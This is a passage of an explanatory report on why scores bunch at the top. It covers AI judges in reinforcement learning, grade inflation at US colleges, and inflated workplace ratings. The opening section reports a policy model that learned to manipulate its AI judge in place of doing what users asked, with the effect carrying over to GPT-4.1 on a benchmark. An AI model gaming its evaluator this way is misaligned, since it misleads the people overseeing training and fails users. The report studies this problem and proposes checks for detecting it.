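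Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned from the stronger judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The table shows how closely each kind agreed with the stronger judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and what happened afterwards.

| Training judge | Agreement | Training judge's scores | Stronger judge's scores |
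|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose to the top of the scale | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the stronger judge | 89.7 | Rose to a high level | Fell by the end |
| Reasoning learned from the stronger judge, 4B and 8B | 85.9 and 89.3 | Rose almost to the top | Kept rising |
| Reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning, 4B and 8B | 85.1 and 86.0 | Rose to a high level | Fell by the end |

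The training judges' scores rose in every case, so they couldn't show which policy models were improving. Liu and colleagues averaged each judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so the bunching at the top wasn't due to a coarse scale.

A judge's agreement with the stronger judge before training didn't predict the outcome either. The judge with rubrics agreed more closely than either of the successful reasoning judges did, yet the scores of the policy models trained with it still eventually fell. Larger judges without reasoning allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it.

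Reading the responses shows that the reasoning judges in the third row were less successful than their scores suggest. The stronger judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policy models, they found it consistently manipulating the judge instead of doing what users had asked. Warning the stronger judge about the tactic in its instructions didn't stop it from working.

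The manipulation also worked on a judge from a different OpenAI model family. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. Policy models that started from two Qwen models scored much lower.

A likely reason is that the smaller judges had learned the stronger judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy model that exploited a smaller judge would also exploit the stronger one. This fits the last row of the table, where reasoning judges that never saw the stronger judge's reasoning produced the usual fall. A drop in a second judge's scores is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise is much weaker evidence that the responses have improved.

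### Judges facing stronger models

Developers often keep using a judge after better models have replaced the ones it scored. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges work after such a change. They divided nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges by three methods on responses from one group, then tested them on responses from both.

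Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. All nine judges trained on the weaker group's responses were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's responses. Training on the stronger group's responses instead raised accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The mismatch between training and test responses seems to matter more than any extra difficulty in spotting stronger models' mistakes. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger group were more accurate on its responses than on the weaker group's.

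Existing judges can be updated without starting from scratch. When Singh and colleagues gave three of the judges further training on the stronger group's responses, two came within a point of judges trained only on those responses. New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

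This experiment shows that a judge can become less accurate even when the judge itself doesn't change. It doesn't show that the judge's scores become more alike, because it measured accuracy on pairs, not the spread of scores. The models also came from different developers and were not successive stages of one policy model. Training a policy model on a judge's scores may reduce accuracy more, because the policy model's responses change in whatever way that judge rewards.

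### Telling real improvement from a worn-out evaluator

When a training evaluator's scores rise and bunch near the top, the policy model may have become uniformly good, or the evaluator may have stopped tracking quality. The average score and the tie rate look the same in both cases. Other measurements can separate them:

| Measurement | If responses have improved | If the evaluator has worn out |
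|---|---|---|
| Average training score | Rises | Rises |
| Tie rate within each prompt | Often rises | Often rises |
| Tests with a known answer, such as running code | More responses pass | No improvement, or fewer pass |
| People compare early and late responses without knowing which is which | They prefer the late ones | They have no preference, or prefer the early ones |
| Accuracy on current pairs whose better response is known | Stays high | Falls towards 50% |
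| Evaluator scores a current response after someone adds a serious mistake | Score drops clearly | Score barely changes |

Both can happen at once, as may have happened in virtual try-on. Responses can improve for a while and then start to exploit the evaluator, so a developer needs to take these measurements throughout training, not only at the end.

The pairs should come from the current policy model. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked 76% of other models' pairs correctly but only 59% of the policy model's own, so an ordinary benchmark would have made it look much more useful than it was. When the policy model's responses have become too similar to compare, adding mistakes to them is a practical way to get pairs with a known answer. The mistakes should vary, since an evaluator may catch a wrong calculation but miss a skipped step.

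If these checks show that the evaluator no longer distinguishes better responses from worse ones, a developer can retrain it on current responses or, if it is a judge, rewrite its instructions. If they show that the responses are uniformly good, the evaluator is working correctly, and harder prompts would be more useful than a new evaluator.

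## Why school grades rise and bunch at the top

Rising school grades, like a policy model's rising scores, can mean either that the work has improved or that the graders have become less demanding. Claybaugh (2025) reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that A's made up 24% of all grades at the college in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. The chance that two grades picked at random would both be A's therefore rose from about 6% in 2005 to about 36% in 2025.

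Claybaugh, the college's dean of undergraduate education, says grades rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped during the year of remote teaching, and have changed little since. Harvard's grading rubric reserves the A for work of "extraordinary distinction". One faculty member told the dean's office that there is "not much resolving power at the top".

### How noise comes to decide honours

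Harvard uses grade point average (GPA), which counts an A as 4.0, to decide who can graduate summa cum laude, its highest honour. The cutoff rose from 3.976 in 2022 to 3.989 in 2025. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), reports that eligibility now depends on GPAs calculated to five decimal places.

Suppose a student takes 32 courses for letter grades, and an A-minus counts as 3.67. One A-minus gives a GPA of 3.98969 and two give 3.97938, so the 2022 cutoff allowed two and the 2025 cutoff allowed only one. A student with one A-minus in 28 courses has a GPA of 3.98821 and misses the 2025 cutoff only because they took fewer courses.

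Luck matters as much. If each of a student's 32 grades has a 1 in 32 chance of being an A-minus, the student will get one on average. But 26% of such students will get two or more and miss the honour, even though their work is as good as that of the others.

The subcommittee concluded that the small differences left near 4.0 reflect noise more than real variation in performance, and proposed ranking students by average percentile rank instead. Ties are also a problem for Harvard's Sophia Freund Prize, which goes to the summa cum laude graduate with the highest GPA. The number of joint winners has risen steeply since 2010.

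### How typical Harvard is

Most American colleges have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Conversable Economist's *Grade inflation evidence from two policies* (2014) quotes a survey by Rojstaczer and Healy in which A was the most common grade at 125 of 135 colleges between 2006 and 2009. At those 125, the share of A's was on average 10 percentage points higher than the share of B's.

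National grade averages remain further below the maximum than Harvard's. *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) compares students who were due to finish high school in 1992 and 2004. Between the two groups, the average first-year college GPA rose from 2.44 to 2.65, out of a maximum of 4.0.

Graduate schools may also have grade inflation. Lee, Kuncel and Sackett's *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university* (2026) found preliminary evidence of it over 22 years at one university, with large differences between programmes.

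### Students choose lenient courses

Average grades can rise without any instructor becoming more generous. Suppose one course has an average grade of 3.5 and another 2.9, and each has half the students. The overall average is 3.2. If 70% of students choose the more lenient course, the overall average rises to 3.32.

*Measuring inflation in grades* (Hernández-Julián and Looney, 2016) uses methods for measuring price inflation to separate the causes of rising grades at Clemson University, a public university in South Carolina, from 1982 to 2001. About a quarter of the rise came from students' choice of courses and another quarter from better students. Almost half remained unexplained, which Sievertsen takes as a sign that instructors were grading the same subjects more leniently.

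Cornell University accidentally tested how much students care about lenient grading. In 1996 its Faculty Senate voted to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts. The university hoped students would be more willing to take strictly graded courses if transcripts showed how strict the grading was. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) notes that Cornell had published the medians online by then but had not yet added them to transcripts. Students could therefore look up which courses were lenient, but employers couldn't tell from a transcript.

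*Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005), an earlier draft by two of the same researchers, analysed more than 800,000 course records from 1990 to 2004. Before Cornell published the medians, a course's past median had no measurable link with its enrolment. Afterwards, a past median one grade point higher was associated with 18% more students. Visits to the web page listing the medians also peaked around course registration.

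The strongest students were less interested in lenient courses. When a course's median rose by a full point, the share of its students with SAT scores of at least 1,450 fell by about 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 35%. (The SAT is a standard college admissions test.)

The effect on the average grade was probably small. Bar and Zussman estimated it at 0.02 points in a rough simulation, while the average rose by about 0.2 points over the whole period. The published article makes a stronger claim, attributing "a significant share of the acceleration" in grade inflation after the policy to course choice. A high median can also be a sign of good teaching, so not everyone who moved to high-median courses was looking for an easy A.

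Course choice increasingly distorted the ranking of students, because they could overtake stronger classmates by choosing easier graders. Bar and Zussman ranked Cornell's economics graduates by GPA, then again after dividing each grade by the average for its course. The mean squared difference between the two rankings was more than three times as large for those who graduated from 2001 onwards as for those who graduated between 1994 and 1997.

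Cornell did eventually add medians to transcripts. NeuroDojo (2024), a blog by a university teacher, reports that it has since stopped, after 15 years.

### Instructors need students and good evaluations

Claybaugh writes that Harvard's instructors want full classrooms because high enrolment guarantees teaching work for graduate students and may help a department win new faculty positions. Student evaluations matter too, especially since Harvard made them compulsory in 2008. Teaching fellows fear that low ratings will hurt their job prospects, and junior professors worry about tenure.

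Harvard's analysis found that grades predict course evaluation scores only weakly and that workload doesn't predict them at all. But Wellesley College's experience suggests that instructors have some reason to fear that stricter grading will hurt their evaluations. Wellesley limited average grades in many courses to a B+ in 2004, and Conversable Economist reports that evaluations then fell in the departments that had graded most generously.

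These findings are compatible. When nearly every course gives mostly A's, grades differ too little between courses to predict much. Wellesley is better evidence of what happens outside that narrow range, such as when an instructor gives many B's.

If evaluations drive inflation, instructors without tenure should grade most generously. One Harvard faculty member said that accurate grading felt possible only after tenure. But Bar and Zussman found no significant difference between the grades that tenured and untenured instructors gave in Cornell's economics department.

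Some of the pressure on grades at Harvard came from concern for students. For about a decade, the college urged faculty to remember that many students were stressed or poorly prepared, and many instructors responded by grading more leniently. Others replaced large exams with frequent small assignments, which some instructors later found were better at rewarding effort than at measuring performance.

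### Nobody gains by being strict alone

About half of the faculty in Claybaugh's survey said they could not give the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. Harvard's subcommittee calls this a collective-action problem, in which each instructor acts sensibly but the result is bad for everyone.

By a rough calculation from Cornell's figures, if one instructor alone lowered a course's median from an A to a B+, and the 18% estimate applied, enrolment would fall by about 12%. If all instructors lowered their medians together, students would have no more lenient course to move to. Gans and Kominers, in *Informative Grading Requires Cross Course Comparability*, cite a comparison with price inflation, in which an instructor who raises grades relative to others harms them, as a firm does when it raises its relative price.

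*Information and Inflation* compares grades at Occidental College, a small college in Los Angeles, before and after instructors began receiving information each semester about average grades across the campus. Grades rose by 0.08 points more in courses that had been below the average than in courses that had been above it, though not in the sciences. Showing instructors how they compared with their colleagues therefore narrowed the differences between courses, partly because grades rose in the stricter ones.

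### How much students have improved

Better students account for some of the rise. At Cornell, average grades rose by nearly 0.08 points between 2000 and 2004, and Bar and Zussman attribute about a third of that to higher SAT scores. Denning and colleagues found that first-year GPA at nine large public universities, including Clemson, rose by 0.019 points a year from 1990 to 2000, and by 0.014 points a year among students with the same background, test scores, major and first courses.

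The best test is to compare students who got the same score on the same exam. Denning and colleagues found two required science courses at a public liberal arts college that had reused their final exams. Between 2001 and 2012, course grades for students with the same exam score rose by 0.06 points a year, or more than half a grade point over a decade. The final exam counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade, so better coursework might explain part of the increase, but the increase is large.

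Harvard has no comparable test. Its students reported spending 6.30 hours a week on each course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, so they may well be working harder. But the rubric reserves A's for extraordinary distinction, and 60% of grades are A's. Better work would have to be very widespread to justify that share.

### Why a school might mix good and ordinary students

Economists have also asked why a whole school might prefer grades that hide differences. Suppose a good graduate is worth 100 to an employer and an ordinary one 60. A school has 90 good students and 10 ordinary ones, and gives them all A's. An employer who knows this will pay each of them 96. The ordinary students gain 36 each and the good ones lose 4 each. Total pay is the same as it would be if grades separated the two groups, so the school needs another reason to give everyone the same grade.

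Chan, Hao and Suen (2007), whose model Sievertsen reviews, supply one: employers can't tell whether a school with many A's has many good students or an easy grading policy. An invented example with two kinds of class, equally common and with 100 students each, shows how this works:

| | Strong class | Weak class |
|---|---|---|
| Good students | 80 | 40 |
| Total pay if only good students get A's | 9,200 | 7,600 |
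| Total pay if the school always gives 80 A's | 8,400 | 8,400 |

1. If employers trust the grades, an A earns 100. A school with a weak class can give 80 A's, pass it off as a strong one and raise its students' total pay from 7,600 to 9,200.
2. Employers realise that schools do this. Only 120 of every 160 A students are good, so they cut the pay for an A to 90.
3. The school still inflates the grades of a weak class. Honest grading would reveal that the class was weak and bring in only 7,600, compared with 8,400.

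The school gains nothing over time, because strong classes lose what weak ones gain. It would do just as well by always grading honestly, but it is tempted to inflate grades each time it has a weak class. Sievertsen adds that inflation spreads between schools in such models, since lenient grading at one school makes it easier for others to grade leniently.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, show that a school can gain by giving students of different ability the same grade, even when employers fully understand its grading. Suppose a school has equal numbers of excellent and ordinary students. A graduate known to be excellent gets a job worth 10, one known to be ordinary gets a job worth 4, and one who is equally likely to be either gets a job worth 8. Separate grades give an average of 7, and a shared grade gives 8. If the middle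 job were worth only 6, separate grades would be better. A shared grade therefore helps when the excellent student loses less from it than the ordinary one gains. With a fixed number of good jobs, though, schools can't all gain this way.

Later models include other effects of lenient grading. In one that Sievertsen describes, employers remember that a school graded generously and distrust the grades of its next graduates, which limits inflation. In another, employers who can no longer rely on grades use social class as a clue to ability, and talented students from poorer families lose most. In a third, lenient grading does some good by giving schools a reason to invest in teaching so that their graduates stand out.

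These models show that it can be rational for schools to hide differences between students, but not that schools do so deliberately. At Harvard, most of the pressure Claybaugh describes came from instructors' individual circumstances, and the administration is now trying to lower grades.

### Why coarse grades can raise effort

Coarse grades may also motivate students to work, a possibility Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) examine in *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* They assume that students care about their rank in the class. Suppose one student scores 80 without effort and 90 with it, while a weaker student scores 50 without effort and 65 with it. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the stronger student comes first either way, so neither has a reason to work.

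Now suppose the teacher gives an A for 85 or more and a B for anything lower. The stronger student has to work to earn the A, because without effort both students would get a B. The coarse grade hides their exact marks but gives the stronger student a reason to study.

This depends on where the boundary lies. If the teacher lowers it to 75, the stronger student gets an A without working, and the incentive disappears. The model therefore supports having few grades, but not giving most students the highest one. Claybaugh describes something similar at Harvard, where students who are sure of an A turn to extra courses or activities outside class.

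### High grades as a record of mastery

On one view, grades should record whether students have mastered the material, so a class full of high grades may be a sign of good teaching. A swimming certificate, for example, is no less useful if every child in the class earns one.

Rinard (2026) argues in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that every student who meets a set standard should be able to get an A-minus, but that this should not apply to the A. Rinard teaches philosophy at Harvard, where the share of A's in philosophy courses rose from 30% to 66% in ten years. In Rinard's course on happiness, written exams will test whether students can explain the main ideas, and everyone who meets the standard can get at least an A-minus. Harder multiple-choice exams will decide who gets an A. Students can help each other prepare for the written exams without hurting their own grades.

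Harvard's subcommittee also separates mastery, which everyone could achieve, from distinction, which only some can. For that reason, the limit on A's that Harvard's faculty approved in May 2026 doesn't apply to A-minuses.

The mastery view can justify high grades, but it supports rising grades only if there is evidence that more students are meeting the same standard. The identical science exams at one college are evidence against that. For *Introductory Astronomy as a Measure of Grade Inflation*, Schombert (2010) gave four University of Oregon classes the same questions between 2007 and 2009 and set fixed boundaries for each grade. Average scores barely changed, and only 8% of students reached the A level. This shows that a fixed standard need not produce mostly A's, but a single instructor chose the boundaries, so they don't show what an A should require elsewhere.

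Even when high grades are fully deserved, though, they don't help an employer choose between two good students.

### What readers of grades do

Employers have started to rely less on grades. Harvard's subcommittee cites national figures showing that 42% of employers screen applicants by GPA, down from 73% before the pandemic. Only 10.5% of internships and 3.0% of jobs advertised at Harvard require a minimum GPA. Many employers test applicants' skills instead. Grade inflation may be only one reason for the change, since hiring practices have shifted in other ways too.

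Admissions deans at law and medical schools told Harvard that they now rely on standardised tests more than they would like, and one law school dean called grades "almost useless". Harvard also heard that some application readers use informal contacts to learn about applicants, which favours students with good connections.

Grades still have some value. Harvard students who got jobs at six leading finance and consulting firms had a median GPA of 3.89, compared with 3.82 for those who got jobs elsewhere. This doesn't show that the firms chose them for their grades, because stronger students may also interview better.

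### Effects on learning and earnings

Higher grades help some students finish college. In Denning and colleagues' comparison, the share of students who graduated rose from 48.7% to 52.5%, and higher first-year GPAs could account for 95% of the increase. This statistical breakdown doesn't prove that higher GPAs caused the increase, but colleges do dismiss students whose GPAs fall too low. Denning and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, since more people get degrees but the average graduate may have learned less.

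The evidence on high schools is better. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, followed students in Los Angeles and Maryland and measured how far each teacher's grades exceeded what the students' test scores and other characteristics would predict. They separately measured how readily teachers passed students instead of failing them. The table shows the effect of having teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient on each measure.

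| | More lenient overall | More lenient at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores the following year | About 0.02 standard deviations lower | No effect |
| High school graduation | 0.8 percentage points lower in Los Angeles, 0.1 in Maryland | 0.2 to 0.5 points higher |
| Later earnings | Lower, up to six years after high school | Possibly slightly higher at first |

The effect on each student is small, but one year of teaching by a more lenient teacher reduces the students' combined lifetime earnings by an estimated $213,872 in present value. Passing students who would otherwise fail, by contrast, can keep them in school. It mainly helped weaker students and had limited long-term effects.

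A likely reason for the losses is that students make less effort. Sievertsen cites a study of college courses in which students studied less when they expected higher grades, and other studies in which stricter standards led to more learning, especially among able students.

Studies from Sweden and France seem to support the opposite conclusion. Sievertsen describes Swedish research in which students from schools with more grade inflation later earned more. In France, the authorities lowered the pass marks after student protests disrupted exams in 1968. Students who only just passed got into courses they could not otherwise have entered, and later earned higher wages.

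Higher grades helped students in both Sweden and France get into further education. In Sweden, some of these opportunities would otherwise have gone to able students from stricter schools. The French students had prepared for an exam they expected to be as hard as usual, so the lower pass mark couldn't have weakened their reason to study, but the results from Los Angeles and Maryland suggest that a permanently lower standard could.

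## Why managers give most employees similar ratings

Annual performance ratings bunch near the top of the scale, much as school grades do. Nearly half of US federal employees received the highest possible rating in fiscal year 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Get Tougher Reviews, Fewer Job Protections* (2026). In *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gives separate figures for two of the scales agencies use.

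| Rating | Five-level scale | Four-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 42.7% | 55.4% |
| Exceeds Fully Successful | 21.7% | 34.2% |
| Fully Successful | About 35% | About 10% |
| Anything lower | About 0.5% | 0.1% |

The 0.5% is an average for 2022 to 2024, and the Fully Successful figures are the remaining percentages. The ratings on the five-level scale have a score entropy of about 1.6 bits, the same as if three levels were used equally often. On the four-level scale, two employees picked at random have a 43% chance of sharing a rating.

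Ratings are similarly concentrated in private firms. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) cites a review in which 60% to 70% of employees were in the top two categories of five-point scales. In the 1980s the drug company Merck rated employees on a 13-category scale, but more than 70% of them were in just three categories.

### Leniency, central tendency and halo

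Researchers distinguish three patterns in ratings. Leniency means giving most people high ratings, central tendency means giving ratings close to the middle, and halo means that one impression of an employee affects the ratings on every dimension. In this invented example, four managers rate the same three employees from 1 to 5, first for accuracy and then for speed.

| Manager | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 |
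|---|---|---|---|
| Rates correctly | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lenient | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Stays near the middle | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Judges everything by accuracy (halo) | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Leniency raises the average, here from 3 to 4.5. A high average could also reflect good work, so confirming leniency requires comparing the ratings with an outside measure, such as sales figures. Central tendency leaves the average at 3 but shrinks the spread. Golman and Bhatia use "centrality bias" more broadly, for ratings that stay too close to the norm even when the norm is high, so Merck's ratings show both patterns.

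Halo appears in the correlation between dimensions. In the example, the accurate employees are slow, but the fourth manager's ratings for accuracy and speed rise and fall together. Halo can also exaggerate the differences between employees. Their correct averages are 3.5, 3 and 2.5, but the fourth manager's are 5, 3 and 1, so a tie rate calculated from overall ratings would miss the halo.

A high correlation between ratings on different dimensions doesn't prove a halo effect, because some people really are good at most parts of their job. The layout of the form can also contribute to the correlation. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter, describes "proximity errors", in which a rating for punctuality affects the rating for dependability because the two are next to each other on the form.

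### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, measured how much ratings depend on who gives them. Their two data sets covered 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions, and the managers also rated themselves.

Having so many raters helps separate the sources of variation in the ratings. If all the raters give a manager high marks, the manager probably performed well. If only the two bosses do, the marks may reflect something about a boss's point of view. If one rater gives higher marks than everyone else on all three dimensions, the difference probably comes from that rater's own rating habits.

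| Source of variation | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The employee's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder reflects the rater's position, such as boss or subordinate. The rater's tendencies include both general strictness and halo.

If only the employee's share of the variation in ratings counts as real differences, a single rating has a reliability of 0.21 to 0.25. Averaging several people's ratings would help, but reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for research, would take seven to nine raters even if their errors were independent. Low reliability also makes it harder for employers to check their hiring tests against ratings. A test that predicted performance perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with one person's ratings. *Selection tests work better than we think they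 do* argues that confusion about this can make good tests look poor.

These ratings were for the managers' own development, so the figures may not apply exactly to annual appraisals. But *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, a later reanalysis of supervisor ratings by Jackson and co-authors, found a similar balance in samples of 392 and 342 employees. Rater-related effects explained more than 49% of the variation, and employees' general performance explained more than 27%. Differences between the dimensions of performance being rated explained little.

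Researchers disagree more about the effect of the rater's position. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all*, argue that earlier studies used unsuitable statistical models, which hid systematic differences between bosses, peers and subordinates. Lance (2008) argues that such differences need not be bias, because people in different positions may offer complementary views of the same employee. This dispute does not change the main result, since Hoffman and colleagues also expected large effects from individual raters and cite an earlier estimate of 72%.

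Managers' ratings can differ for reasons other than error. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service firm differed widely in how they rated employees of similar quality. They point out that a supervisor with highly rated staff may be lenient or may be better at getting good work out of people.

Ratings can still carry useful information. *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2016) examines ratings at one US firm from 2001 to 2007. They varied considerably, both between employees and for the same employee over time, and were related to pay rises, promotions and dismissals. Those relationships show that the firm acted on its ratings, but they are weaker evidence that the ratings were accurate.

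### Ratings that decide pay are more generous

Managers give higher ratings when the ratings have consequences. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies covering 57,775 ratings. Each study compared ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, with ratings for research or employee development. The administrative ratings averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher, after a correction for unreliable measurement.

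Without the correction, the gap was 0.25. If 16% of employees would get the top rating in a confidential survey, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 23%.

The effect was larger in realistic conditions:

| Comparison | Average gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Workplace studies / laboratory studies | 0.41 / 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations / student raters | 0.50 / 0.22 |
| Rating a subordinate / rating a superior | 0.40 / 0.09 |

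Some of these groups contain only six to eight studies. Results also varied greatly between studies, and roughly half of the earlier research had found no such effect. Three studies supplied 92% of all the ratings, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally so that those three would not dominate the result.

### What accuracy costs a manager

Managers usually gain nothing from rating accurately. A low rating can start an argument with someone the manager works with every day, and it may cost that person a pay rise. Jawahar and Williams list avoiding the argument and protecting the pay rise as reasons for inflating ratings, along with the hope of encouraging a struggling employee. Some managers also mark rebellious subordinates down.

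The economists Prendergast and Topel turned this choice into a model in 1996. Their manager doesn't own the firm, so the employee's bonus comes out of someone else's money. Kusterer and Sliwka (2022), in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, use a version in which the manager's preferred rating is:

rating = best estimate + (concern for the employee × employee's gain per point) / cost of inaccuracy

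The weight a manager gives to accuracy reflects both their own wish to be right and any reward or penalty from the employer. If the manager's concern for the employee multiplied by the employee's gain from a higher rating is 2, and the weight on accuracy is 0.2, the manager adds 10 points to the rating. Doubling that weight halves the addition to 5 points. If the employee gains nothing from a higher rating, the manager adds nothing.

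Some managers care more about their employees than others do, so a high rating may reflect either good work or the manager's fondness for the employee. Employers therefore can't correct for inflated ratings by subtracting the same number of points from everyone.

Employers may also have a reason to tolerate leniency. According to Kusterer and Sliwka, an experiment in *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) found that mistakenly low ratings reduced effort more than mistakenly high ones.

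### How uncertainty pulls ratings together

A manager who cares only about accuracy will still compress ratings, because nobody sees an employee's performance perfectly. Someone who had an excellent month may be an excellent employee or may have been lucky. The best estimate therefore lies between what the manager saw and the average for all employees:

best estimate = average + reliability × (observed performance − average)

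In Golman and Bhatia's example, employees' competence has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, and the manager's observation error has a standard deviation of 6. Reliability is therefore 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64, so the manager's estimate keeps 64% of an employee's apparent distance from the mean. An employee who appears to be a 60 is estimated at 56.4, and one who appears to be a 40 is estimated at 43.6. The 20-point gap shrinks to 12.8 even if the manager is not being kind or avoiding conflict.

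Golman and Bhatia then suppose that the manager considers it six times as bad to rate someone too low as too high. The manager should then choose a rating that has only a 1 in 7 chance of being too low, which adds 5.1 points to each estimate. The table extends their example to a manager who has less information about employees.

| Error in what the manager sees | Best estimates for a 60 and a 40 | Ratings when too low is six times worse |
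|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 and 40.0 | 60.0 and 40.0 |
| 6 | 56.4 and 43.6 | 61.5 and 48.7 |
| 12 | 53.1 and 46.9 | 60.2 and 54.0 |

The employee who appeared weaker gains more. With an error of 6, that employee is rated 8.7 points above what the manager saw, while the other is rated 1.5 points above.

The narrower gap accurately reflects what the manager knows, and stretching the scores back out would only exaggerate the effect of luck. Rounding, however, loses information. If a 3 on a five-point scale covers everything from 45 to 55, the two best estimates in the last row both become a 3, even though the manager had some reason to prefer one employee.

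Compression also weakens the incentive to work. An employee who improves by 10 points can expect a rating only 6.4 points higher when the error is 6, and 3.1 points higher when it is 12.

### Testing the explanations

Kusterer and Sliwka tested these ideas in an online experiment with 780 worker-supervisor pairs. The workers typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each supervisor saw the worker's results for either one page or four, then rated the worker's performance across all ten pages on a scale from 0 to 100.

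| Condition | Average performance | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's pay is fixed, one page seen | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Worker's pay depends on the rating, one page seen | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Same, but the supervisor earns more for accuracy | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Worker's pay depends on the rating, four pages seen | 42.7 | 50.4 |

Supervisors rated workers about 8 points higher when the ratings decided the workers' pay, even though the supervisors and workers were strangers and did not have to face each other afterwards. Supervisors can therefore be lenient without fearing conflict, though that fear may add to leniency in a real office. Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of the increase.

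Supervisors compressed ratings less when they saw more pages, as both models predict. When a worker's observed score was 10 points higher, supervisors gave a rating about 5 points higher if they had seen one page and 7 points higher if they had seen four. Golman and Bhatia's model also predicts less leniency with better information, but the average rating barely fell, so the experiment supports their account of compression better than their account of inflation.

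The overall spread of ratings was misleading. With four pages, ratings followed performance more closely, yet their standard deviation fell slightly, from 25.2 to 23.7, because supervisors made fewer mistakes. Both figures were well above the standard deviation of the workers' actual performance, about 15.5.

Kusterer and Sliwka measured how willing each supervisor was to share money with a stranger. When ratings decided pay, the more generous supervisors were, somewhat unexpectedly, no more lenient than the others, but they spent 28% longer on the task and rated more accurately. For a supervisor with little interest in the task, a high rating may be the easiest one to give.

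*Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023), a later version of the study, examines how well an employer who knew about these biases could predict performance from the ratings. Ratings tended to be less informative when pay depended on them and more informative when supervisors saw more pages.

### Whether federal employees deserve their ratings

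High ratings may be correct if an employer hires well and dismisses people who can't do the job. If an agency could hire exactly the best 20% of its applicants, its employees would average 1.4 standard deviations above the average applicant, and their abilities would vary less than half as much as applicants' abilities do.

This helps explain why almost no federal employees are rated below Fully Successful. It doesn't explain as well why so many are rated Outstanding, because most people hired would be only a little above the hiring cut-off. If only 2.3% of applicants could do outstanding work, 11% of employees could, far fewer than the 43% or 55% who received that rating. However, an easier standard for outstanding work could justify a much larger share.

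In September 2026, OPM capped high ratings at 40% (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). It argues that a working system would not give close to half of employees the top rating. This argument assumes what the distribution of ratings should look like. OPM also contrasts the ratings with the public's low trust in government, but people may distrust politicians without thinking badly of civil servants' work. A survey of federal employees is more relevant, since only 47% agreed that their work unit meaningfully recognised differences in performance.

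The best evidence concerns federal senior executives, about 96% of whom received one of the top two ratings in 2023. OPM's *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025) discusses the 2014 scandal over manipulated waiting times at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That year, 80% of the department's senior executives received one of the top two ratings. Many of them may have had nothing to do with the scandal, but the ratings gave little sign of a serious management failure.

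Agencies could test for inflation by asking managers to rate the same employees twice, once officially and once in confidence for research. If the official ratings were higher, the gap would show roughly how much managers had raised them because official ratings have consequences. The comparison would miss cases where a manager sincerely overrates an employee. Finding those would require a second rater or an independent record of the work.

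## Where AI judges resemble human graders and where they differ

Leniency, central tendency and halo are patterns in scores, so researchers can look for them in an AI judge's scores as they do in a manager's. Four studies from 2026 did this with methods from research on human raters. AI judges differed in strictness far more than trained human graders do, while the evidence on central tendency and halo is mixed.

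### How strict AI judges are

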